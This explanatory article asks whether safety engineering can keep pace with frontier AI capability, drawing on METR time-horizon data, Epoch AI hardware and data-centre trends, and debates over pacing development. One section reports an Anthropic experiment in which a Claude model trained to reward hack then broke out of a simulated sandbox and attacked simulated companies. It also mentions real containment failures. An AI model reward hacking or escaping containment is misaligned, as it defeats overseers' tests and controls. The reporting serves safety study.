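# Engineering as a bottleneck for AI safety: can hardware and systems work keep pace with frontier models?

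## What does it mean to call engineering a bottleneck for AI safety?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It can write software, answer scientific questions and, with access to a computer, carry out long tasks on its own. Making it safe requires knowing how a safe model should behave, but also building data centres that protect it from theft, sealed environments for testing it, monitoring that catches misbehaviour, and perhaps chips that could let outsiders verify how a developer is using them. Some authors think this work advances more slowly than the models and therefore limits how safely anyone can develop AI. No standard text sets out the whole argument; different people argue for different parts of it, often in passing.

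On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. The delay is meant to allow time to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches human intentions), according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report.

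### How developers train, test and run a model

A model consists largely of its weights, the learned numbers that set the strength of the connections in a network of simple processing units, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides development into six stages that overlap in practice: collecting data, pre-training, post-training, integration into a product, release, and monitoring after release.

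Data collection is partly an engineering job, since developers need filters to remove dangerous or private material from a very large body of text. In pre-training, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples and adjust the weights when it makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model, and engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. The safety engineering at this stage is mostly security, because the weights are now stored on physical machines and somebody may try to steal or tamper with them.

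Post-training refines the result. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks inside a training environment (software that contains a task and a way of scoring it) and receives a reward for success. A bug in the environment can train the wrong behavior. For example, it may let the model collect the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking, and training then reinforces the cheating.

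Developers test the model during training and again before release, usually in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Containment means keeping a model in training or testing from reaching systems it is not authorised to use. It depends on network settings, isolation software and live monitoring, and it failed at more than one company in 2026. Running a trained model is called inference. After release, the safety systems for inference include filters that block harmful requests and answers, and tools that detect misuse across many users.

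### Safety research and safety engineering

Safety research is the work of finding out what would make a model safe, while safety engineering is the work of building and operating the systems that make it safe to train and use: security, isolation, monitoring, test infrastructure and verification hardware. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contains an example of each, both concerning flawed training environments.

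Anthropic's researchers suspected that reward hacking, or cheating in training, makes a model behave badly elsewhere. To test this, they deliberately trained a large Claude model on 80 real environments that models could cheat. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, the model then tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside companies. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. The experiment showed that heavy reward hacking can make a model willing to take long sequences of harmful actions to finish a task.

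By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them, partly because a human had to judge every flagged case. In April it froze all changes to the environments for roughly a month. Its staff rebuilt the software around a common specification, flagged more than 10 percent of the environments as faulty, and required a new certification for each one they repaired. This work mostly required staff, working software and a pause in changes, rather than new ideas about AI.

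The two kinds of work contribute to each other, and the boundary between them is unclear, but neither can replace the other. Anthropic notes that containment and monitoring catch dangerous actions but don't show why the model took them.

### What makes a step a bottleneck

A bottleneck is the slowest necessary step in a process. When several necessary steps run side by side, the result arrives with the last of them:

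T = max(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer needs a method for detecting deception, which will take 6 months, and an isolated data centre, which will take 24. If the two proceed in parallel, finding the method in 3 months still leaves the finishing date at 24 months, and only faster construction brings it forward. If construction cannot start until the research is done, the times add up and a saving on either one helps. Calling engineering *the* bottleneck therefore assumes that much of the work can proceed in parallel, or that engineering takes up nearly all of the time.

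The slowest step is also harmless if it finishes before anyone needs the result. Three more terms are useful here. The lead time, L, runs from the decision to build something until it works at the scale needed. A doubling time, d, is the time in which a growing quantity doubles. The quantity could be a model's time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. If a safeguard becomes necessary once capability reaches k times today's level, and construction starts today, then

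lag = L − d × log₂(k)

Suppose a safeguard has a lead time of 24 months and becomes necessary when AI capability reaches eight times today's level. If capability doubles every 4 months, it reaches that level in three doublings, or 12 months, so the safeguard comes 12 months late. If capability doubles every 2 months, the safeguard comes 18 months late. Developers can shrink this lag by building faster or starting earlier. Pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth or release of AI capability without stopping it, shrinks the lag by lengthening the doubling time.

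### The argument in four premises

Put together from its scattered parts, the argument runs as follows.

1. Safety at the frontier needs certain engineered systems.
2. These systems have long lead times.
3. AI capability grows faster than anyone can deliver them.
4. Developers will not wait for them of their own accord.

Therefore governments should set the pace of AI development.

The four premises are empirical because measurements or track records could count for or against them, although whether a given system is needed also depends on how much risk one accepts. The conclusion is a judgement about what governments should do, and it does not follow from the premises alone. It also requires that delaying safeguards does more harm than delaying benefits, that governments can slow development, and that somebody uses the extra time to build the missing systems.

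Few people in this debate deny that safety needs engineered systems. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which came out of a meeting with participants from 13 countries, lists secure infrastructure for outside testers and hardware-enabled mechanisms among its priorities. These mechanisms are functions built into a chip or its housing that prove or limit how the chip is used. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI, and that the right choices can make it very small. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this an "operational excellence" theory of alignment. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he considers even Anthropic's standards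 badly inadequate for the superintelligence that the company is racing to build. His objection is compatible with premise 1, because a system can be necessary without being sufficient, but it raises the possibility that research is the slower step.

Developers' own plans give mixed evidence on whether safety engineering has long lead times. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals, that it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thinks powerful AI may arrive. By October it had built prototypes of isolated working environments, but had not concentrated on the corresponding physical security. The roadmap also records that staff finished an automated system for attacking the company's own safeguards ahead of a January 2027 target. "Engineering" therefore covers jobs with very different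 lead times, so premise 2 needs to be checked separately for each system.

### Who says that safety is falling behind

Premise 3 has the most prominent supporters, though they don't all make the same claim. Bengio and colleagues write in the Singapore Consensus that "investments in AI capabilities continue to outpace safety efforts". This claim concerns money and effort, and they propose more investment in research as the remedy.

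*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, distinguishes three "pacing problems": governance moves more slowly than technology, safety progresses more slowly than capabilities, and standards take too long to develop (four to five years for one on AI risk management). The second is closest to premise 3. In support of it, the report cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who described capability progress as exponential or faster and progress in controlling AI as "linear at best, if not constant". This is an expert's impression, which the report does not back with measurements, and it concerns the *science* of control. If Yampolskiy is right, research is the bottleneck and faster construction would advance safety very little.

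Amodei (2026) comes closer to describing engineering as a bottleneck. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, he calls for developers to slow capability growth so that risk prevention "has time to keep up". One of his reasons is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. He thinks this process has begun and could move faster than people's ability to understand and control the results. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, the extra time would go to operational excellence, alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and testing. That list mixes engineering with research, and Amodei does not claim that engineering is the slowest part.

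None of these three statements compares the growth of capability with the time it takes to deliver a secure data centre or a verifiable chip. They show that worry about safety in general is widespread, which is a weaker claim than premise 3. The Singapore Consensus also finds that many recent AI incidents were preventable with existing methods. Bengio and colleagues describe a gap between the state of the art and the state of practice, and they want stronger incentives and accountability to close it. Where this gap is the problem, developers may be unwilling to do the work, and neither faster research nor shorter lead times would change that.

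### Would developers wait?

Premise 4 is about willingness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists competitive pressure to put speed before safety among the ways AI differs from older high-risk industries. Those industries learned gradually from accidents, whereas some AI harms could be irreversible or global. This difference matters to the whole argument because it is the reason not to let safety lag and catch up later, as it has elsewhere. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says that a race between a handful of unencumbered companies for customers and investors' cash is a recipe for the worst possible outcomes, and he questions whether the industry should police itself at all.

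Anthropic's conduct is evidence against the strongest form of the premise. Earlier in 2026 the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that, besides the six-week delay, the company has announced a 14-day waiting period during which a new model may not be used to develop its successor. But these delays last only weeks, and they are at one company. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, but for the same reason, the first company to wait longer would risk falling behind. He is also asking for legislation, which suggests that he does not expect voluntary delays to be enough.

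Even if all four premises hold, a government would have to decide when to act. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. A slowdown may also create a hardware overhang, in which computing power accumulates while development is slow and allows a sudden jump when the slowdown ends.

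### Why efficiency cuts both ways

Cheaper computation lowers the cost of safety work that relies on inference, such as checking every action of an AI agent or repeating a test thousands of times. It also makes it easier to train and run a dangerous model. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models safety research, capability research and customers as competing for the same chips. Its reference case assumes that they receive 5, 50 and 45 percent of compute, respectively. If each chip did twice as much work and the shares stayed the same, safety research would have twice the computation, but capability research would still have ten times as much as safety research.

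Software has the same double effect. When algorithmic efficiency improves, developers need less compute to reach a given level of performance, so more people can obtain strong capabilities. One way to do this is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot push the frontier forward because it needs a stronger model to copy from, but it can spread abilities that were recently at the frontier to developers who have built none of the safeguards.

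## How fast are AI capabilities growing, and how can that be compared with engineering work?

The best-known measure of AI capability comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR estimates that the length of task frontier models can complete doubles every three to seven months, depending on which years are included. Other benchmarks suggest similar rates, but most use tasks that a computer can mark, and models do much worse on everyday work inside AI companies.

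### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and uses the average time of the successful attempts as the task's length. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. The 80% horizon is defined the same way and is shorter because it requires a higher chance of success.

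A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes human professionals, not how long the model works on it. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The professionals come to each task without background knowledge, as a new employee would, so someone who knows the project might need much less time.

In January, METR (2026) estimated the 50% horizon at about 4 minutes for an early version of GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives it an uncertainty interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

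### Where the three doubling times come from

METR's January release contains three doubling times, which differ mainly in the models they cover.

| Doubling time | Models released | Data behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (METR rounds this to 7 months) | since 2019 | old task suite for models before 2023, new suite afterwards |
| 131 days (about 4 months) | since 2023 | new suite only; uncertainty interval 107 to 161 days |
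| 89 days (about 3 months) | since 2024 | new suite only; fewest models, no published interval |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) is the source of the seven-month doubling time, and it suggested that growth may have sped up in 2024. Later in 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* gave four months as a possible doubling time for 2024. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, estimated 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon. Results on the institute's own cyber tasks exceeded the post-2024 trend in 2026.

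The 89-day figure is the least certain of the three. Changing the task suite alone moved it from 109 days to 89. The new suite has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. METR also corrected a mistake in its calculations in March, after publishing all three figures.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis treating the human task times as uncertain. The doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but an error as large as the typical difference between two people shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The growth rate is therefore more reliable than any single model's horizon.

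In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) estimated how hard the 228 tasks are for 26 AI models and found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 started near the bottom of that easy stretch, so part of the rapid growth after 2023 may come from measuring progress by task length. The essay *METR Time Horizons* gives another reason to expect a slowdown, predicting that growth will drop back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of developers' compute.

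METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), showed no sign of that slowdown. It added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), growth remained exponential for some capabilities, but judgment lagged behind. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

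### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which allows comparisons between models tested on different benchmarks. Epoch's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra put it at 167, up from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. Two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have since taken the top places.

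Epoch estimates that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that rule, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months at Epoch's rate and every 3.7 months at OpenAI's. This is only a rough check, because the rule comes from METR's data.

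### Is growth speeding up?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well different curves predicted results that weren't used to fit them. Three of four capability measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models (models that work through intermediate steps before answering). This explanation covers a past change of pace, but not whether AI systems are now speeding up the research that produces their successors.

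METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how fast AI capabilities are growing. It found that Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI use, though METR considers that share very uncertain.

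Anthropic had earlier found no sustained twofold speed-up due to AI. The two findings are compatible, because if AI accounts for 80 percent of the additional 0.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than double.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Critics also question METR's independence because it relies on the company's cooperation, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

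The answer also depends on which models one counts. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the growth rate otherwise unchanged, but he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out. Naam replies that much of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR, by contrast, is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

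The evidence that Anthropic has recently accelerated is fairly good, but it doesn't show that the whole frontier has doubled its speed. OpenAI's rate of 16.4 points a year is only about a sixth higher than Epoch's figure of 14.

### Growth on real work

Naam mainly objects that benchmarks exaggerate both what models can do and how fast they improve. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, he estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. These 80% horizons are much shorter than those extrapolated from the ECI, which are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

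OpenAI's figures look less discouraging at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October, agents' estimated success rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. By October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. If the tasks were comparable, the length that agents could handle at a 23 percent success rate more than doubled in seven months. OpenAI cautions that staff may have changed which tasks they handed over as the models improved. If they handed over harder ones, the figures understate the progress.

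Epoch's staff found a similar gap between scores and usefulness. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's daily work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. For safety engineering, this means the shortest doubling times apply to well-specified tasks, while reliable performance on messy work has grown more slowly so far.

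### Why the rates cannot be subtracted

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that the compute a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.5 each year, doubling roughly every 20 months. Comparing this with a four-month doubling time for AI capability doesn't show that capability grows five times as fast as hardware, because the hardware figure measures calculations per dollar and the capability figure measures hours of human work. Neither figure measures how long it takes to build a secure data centre.

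Another difficulty is that an index has no natural zero. GPT-6 Astra's rise from 150 to 167 looks like an increase of 11 percent. If Epoch subtracted 100 from every score, the same two models would score 50 and 67, an increase of 34 percent. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has units of constant size. A higher score is evidence that one model is better than another, but it does not measure how much better.

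Danger also does not grow in proportion to task length. A model whose horizon grows from 16 to 32 hours may gain no harmful ability, or it may become able to break out of a sandbox that held its predecessor. Safety engineers need to know when models will cross such thresholds, and a growth rate helps them predict this only if they know roughly where the thresholds lie.

### How many doublings fit into a project?

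One can still ask how much the measured capability would grow while engineers complete a project. If the lead time is L and the doubling time is d, the number of doublings is

n = L / d

and the time horizon grows by a factor of 2ⁿ. The table gives the results for a three-year project and for one of six weeks, the length of the delay that Anthropic announced in November.

| Doubling time | Six-week project | Three-year project |
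|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 0.2 doublings (1.15-fold) | 5.1 doublings (35-fold) |
| 4 months | 0.35 doublings (1.3-fold) | 9 doublings (512-fold) |
| 89 days | 0.5 doublings (1.4-fold) | 12.3 doublings (about 5,000-fold) |

The dispute about doubling times hardly matters for a six-week project, but over three years it changes the projected task length by a factor of more than 100. Starting from a horizon of 16 hours, 35-fold growth would lead to tasks that take a person about 14 working weeks, 512-fold growth to tasks that take about four working years, and 5,000-fold growth to tasks that take about 40 working years.

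These numbers extrapolate a trend that could break, and they are not predictions of harm. Nobody has measured horizons anywhere near that long. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence even in that conclusion, and a three-year project extends well past that period. The comparison does show that a six-week repair will be finished while models are much like today's, while the designers of a three-year project must plan for models they cannot test.

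### Lag and warning time

The earlier formula for the lag assumed that construction starts today. More generally,

lag = lead time − warning time

where warning time runs from the decision to build a safeguard to the moment when developers need it.

If a safeguard takes three years to build and a developer decides to build it one year before it is needed, it arrives two years late. If the developer decides three years ahead, it arrives on time, even though the engineers work no faster.

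METR's three doubling times leave very different amounts of time to build safeguards. If construction of the three-year safeguard starts now and it becomes necessary after five more doublings of the time horizon, it will be one month late at a doubling time of seven months, 16 months late at four months and about 21 months late at 89 days.

An early decision has to rest on weak evidence. If a safeguard becomes necessary when models can complete tasks of one working month, or about 160 hours, a seven-month doubling time means a developer would have to start the three-year project when the horizon was about 4.5 hours, a little below the value METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5. With a four-month doubling time, the horizon at the start would be only 19 minutes, less than a third of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Few people would pay for an expensive safeguard against month-long autonomous work when models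 still fail half the time at 19-minute tasks. This is the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe, and it gets worse as the doubling time shrinks.

Forecasts can extend the warning, but their errors are sometimes longer than a short project. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and her 20th percentile was about 15 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At a seven-month doubling time, the increase from Opus 4.5's horizon should have taken about eight months. If the estimate is right, anyone who had planned by the long-run trend lost more than five months of warning from this one release. At the low end of the estimate's uncertainty interval, however, the horizon had not grown at all.

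## How fast do chips, data centres and power supply improve?

AI chips deliver roughly 50 percent more calculation per dollar each year. The largest data centres have grown several times faster than that, because companies have also bought far more chips. Building a data centre takes about two years, and power plants and chip factories can take longer.

### The single chip

Developers train and run frontier models mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia and on chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Epoch AI estimates price-performance by dividing the combined peak performance of all AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them. By this measure, performance per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year after inflation since 2023 (90 percent confidence interval 36 to 66 percent), doubling every 1.7 years. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues give a similar figure,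 a factor of 1.5 a year.

The growth was uneven. Price-performance rose by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, so the average rate is a poor guide to any single year. Over a longer period, the average holds up. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and has roughly 200 times the performance, so price-performance also improved by about 49 percent a year over those nine years.

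Other properties of chips improve at similar or slightly lower rates. The leading chips do 40 percent more calculation per unit of energy each year (Rahman, 2024, *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*). Chip speed, measured in 16-bit operations per second, rises by 36 percent a year and doubles every 2.3 years (Rahman, *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*).

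Memory has kept up with these rates in recent chips. AI chips keep model weights in high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor and supplies data quickly. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 80 gigabytes at 3.35 terabytes a second for Nvidia's H100, and 180 gigabytes at 8 terabytes a second for the B200. The B200 therefore has 2.25 times the capacity and 2.4 times the speed. The two chips reached customers about two years apart, so capacity and speed each grew by around 50 percent a year, although one pair of chips is too little to establish a trend.

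### Why fast arithmetic is not enough

A chip can only calculate with numbers that have reached its processor. When a model writes an answer, it produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chips have to read the weights from memory again for each new token. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through the consequences for Kimi K2.6, an openly available model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. Calculation and reading can overlap, so the slower of the two sets the time:

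t = max(t_compute, t_memory)

At half a byte each, the weights take up 500 gigabytes. The rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes a second, so one complete reading takes at least

500 GB ÷ 576 TB/s ≈ 0.87 milliseconds

Unless many people are using the rack at once, the arithmetic for a token takes less time than this, so processors that calculated twice as fast would not finish the answer any sooner.

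Serving many users together makes better use of the processors, because they read the weights once for everyone. In Epoch AI's calculation, with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, arithmetic speed becomes the limit only above about 870 simultaneous users. But when the chips process the prompt itself, arithmetic speed is the limit from the start, because they can work on all the prompt's tokens in parallel.

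A new chip can look much better on paper than it is in use. A rack of GB300s does arithmetic 50 percent faster than a rack of GB200s and has about 54 percent more memory, but its memory is no faster. If memory speed was the limit, each user still gets answers at the same rate, although the larger memory leaves room for more users.

Memory size can also be the limit. While a model works on a request, it stores intermediate results for every token to avoid recomputing them. For Kimi K2.6 these take up about 280 megabytes per user at 8,000 tokens, and so about 4.5 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens, a length typical of AI agents working through large amounts of code. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026), a paper on hardware for AI agents, describes systems that use neither their full arithmetic speed nor their full memory speed because their memory has no room for more work. It names the connections between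 chips as the next bottleneck after memory.

Those connections matter because a 500-gigabyte model does not fit on one chip. The chips that share it have to exchange results constantly, and each waits if the others' results arrive late. Epoch AI compared its calculation with 111 test runs on real hardware and got the best fit by assuming that chips reach 65 percent of their advertised arithmetic speed and only 30 percent of their advertised memory speed. The memory figure includes time spent moving data between chips.

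In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index of inference capacity that accounts for memory and chip-to-chip connections. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, on this index, the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Recent hardware has therefore relieved some of the memory and networking limits. But in May, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, well ahead of supply, though its evidence on demand was indirect.

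### The largest systems and sites

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. They define an AI supercomputer as a system on a single campus that can support the training of large models. Among systems that ranked in the world's top ten when they opened, performance grew by a factor of 2.5 a year. More chips and better chips contributed equally:

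1.6 (number of chips) × 1.6 (performance per chip) ≈ 2.5

Each year, the hardware cost of these systems grew 1.9-fold and their power needs doubled. Performance per watt improved by 34 percent a year, so most of the additional performance required more electricity. A company that could get no more power for a site could still install more efficient chips, but with efficiency gains of 34 to 40 percent a year, doubling the site's performance would take more than two years.

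Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, though the data include about half of the systems used for the 25 largest training runs. They found that companies' leading systems grew 2.7-fold a year and public ones 1.9-fold, so universities and governments have a shrinking share of the hardware.

The largest sites have since grown faster. Epoch AI measures them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. In September 2024 the largest site was Colossus 1 in Memphis, with 100,000 H100-equivalents. By November 2026 it was Colossus 2, in the same city, with 1.5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. SpaceXAI owns both sites.

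From August 2024 to mid-2026, the record for computing power grew 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. Only ten sites and expansions set a record in that time, and when Epoch AI varied its estimates to reflect their likely errors, the growth factor ranged from 2.3 to 5.1. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity doubled every 10 months, which is 2.3-fold growth a year. Dividing 3.3 by 2.3 gives about 1.4-fold annual growth in computing power per watt, which agrees with Rahman's 40 percent.

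Epoch AI does not expect any site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027. It then projects 3.5 million H100-equivalents at a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and 3.7 million at Meta's Hyperion by January 2028, which would put the record for largest site back on trend. A training run can be smaller or larger than a single site, because owners may divide a site among several jobs and developers can link several sites for one job.

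### Better chips or more money?

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Some of that growth comes from cheaper computation and the rest from higher spending:

growth in compute = growth in compute per dollar × growth in spending

With price-performance rising by a factor of 1.49 a year, spending has to account for the remainder:

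5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 3.4

Epoch separately estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, which is close to this. Because the factors multiply, their shares of the growth have to be compared on a logarithmic scale. Better price-performance accounts for log(1.49) ÷ log(5), or about a quarter, and spending for about three quarters. The split is approximate because the price-performance figure starts in 2023 and the training compute figure in 2020.

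If spending on training stayed level and chips kept improving at the same rate, the fivefold increase that now takes one year would take four years. Growth in training compute therefore depends mainly on whether companies keep finding more money to spend and whether suppliers can build enough chips, data centres and power capacity to meet demand.

Training compute has grown twice as fast as the performance of the leading supercomputers in Pilz and colleagues' data. Part of the difference comes from longer training runs. A developer can extend its runs from one month to three, but can't keep tripling their length every year.

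### How long construction takes

Lead times depend on how much compute a company wants. Epoch AI made these estimates in 2025:

| What the company needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | about $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
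| A major upgrade of a chip factory | about $30 billion | about 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | about $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

When a chip factory is upgraded, the manufacturing equipment, most of it from the Dutch company ASML, takes 12 to 18 months to arrive. The chipmaker then has to install it and raise the share of working chips to an acceptable level. Between 2010 and 2020, new American chip factories took about two and a half years to build, not counting permits. Federal environmental reviews averaged around four and a half years in much of that period, though Epoch expects them to be less of an obstacle now.

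The estimate for power plants is optimistic. The largest American plants have taken two to six years to build, and Epoch AI chose the low end because it thinks strong demand from AI companies may overcome some of the usual obstacles. Pilz and colleagues consider power the constraint most likely to stop single sites from growing. If their trend continues, the leading system of 2030 would need two million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts of electricity. They think the industry can probably supply the chips and the money, but 9 gigawatts is the output of about nine nuclear reactors and more than any existing industrial facility uses. Spreading a training run over several sites would reduce the power needed at each one, though the sites together would still need the electricity.

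Epoch AI has used satellite images and permits to measure how long a gigawatt-scale data centre takes to build. It puts the time at 2.1 years, from the first visible land clearing until a full gigawatt of capacity is online. The full lead time is longer because it also includes design, financing, permitting and any wait for a grid connection before construction starts.

Over 2.1 years, METR's time horizon would grow about 12-fold if it doubled every seven months and almost 80-fold if it doubled every four. This growth matters for safeguards built into a new site's walls, wiring or power supply, but those that fit into an existing building don't have to wait for construction.

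Determined companies can build much faster. Colossus 1 had its first 100,000 chips running after 122 days, instead of the typical one to two years. Epoch AI gives this as a reason to doubt its own estimates, and adds that companies could apply for permits before they have the money. Nobody has shown that the same speed is possible for a new chip factory.

### Will longer lead times slow the growth of compute?

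Epoch AI argued in 2025 that lead times will grow as AI compute expands. Because the returns on AI are very uncertain, investors are unlikely to fund a thousandfold expansion all at once. They will fund perhaps a tenfold expansion, see how much the products earn, and then decide on the next. Each expansion needs bigger construction projects than the one before, so the results take longer to arrive and the next decision comes later. Epoch's best guess was that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time, though the same article also treats 8 months as its baseline and 4 months as plausible.

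The article applies this to OpenAI, which then had compute worth about $15 billion and was expanding it 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times would delay that until about 2035.

Epoch makes an exception for training runs, because the argument is about a company's total stock of compute, and a company can give training a larger share. Epoch thought this could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another one to two years, after which its growth would also have to slow.

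Longer build times slow growth only if companies wait for one project to show results before ordering the next. Otherwise, if a project takes a year longer to build, the company can order it a year earlier and still have it on the original date. Some companies clearly don't wait for results. In Epoch AI's records, the timeline of Colossus 2 begins in February 2025, the month Colossus 1 reached 200,000 chips.

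Spending in 2026 has also contradicted the forecast so far. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, both faster than the 2.2-fold growth that was forecast to decline. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

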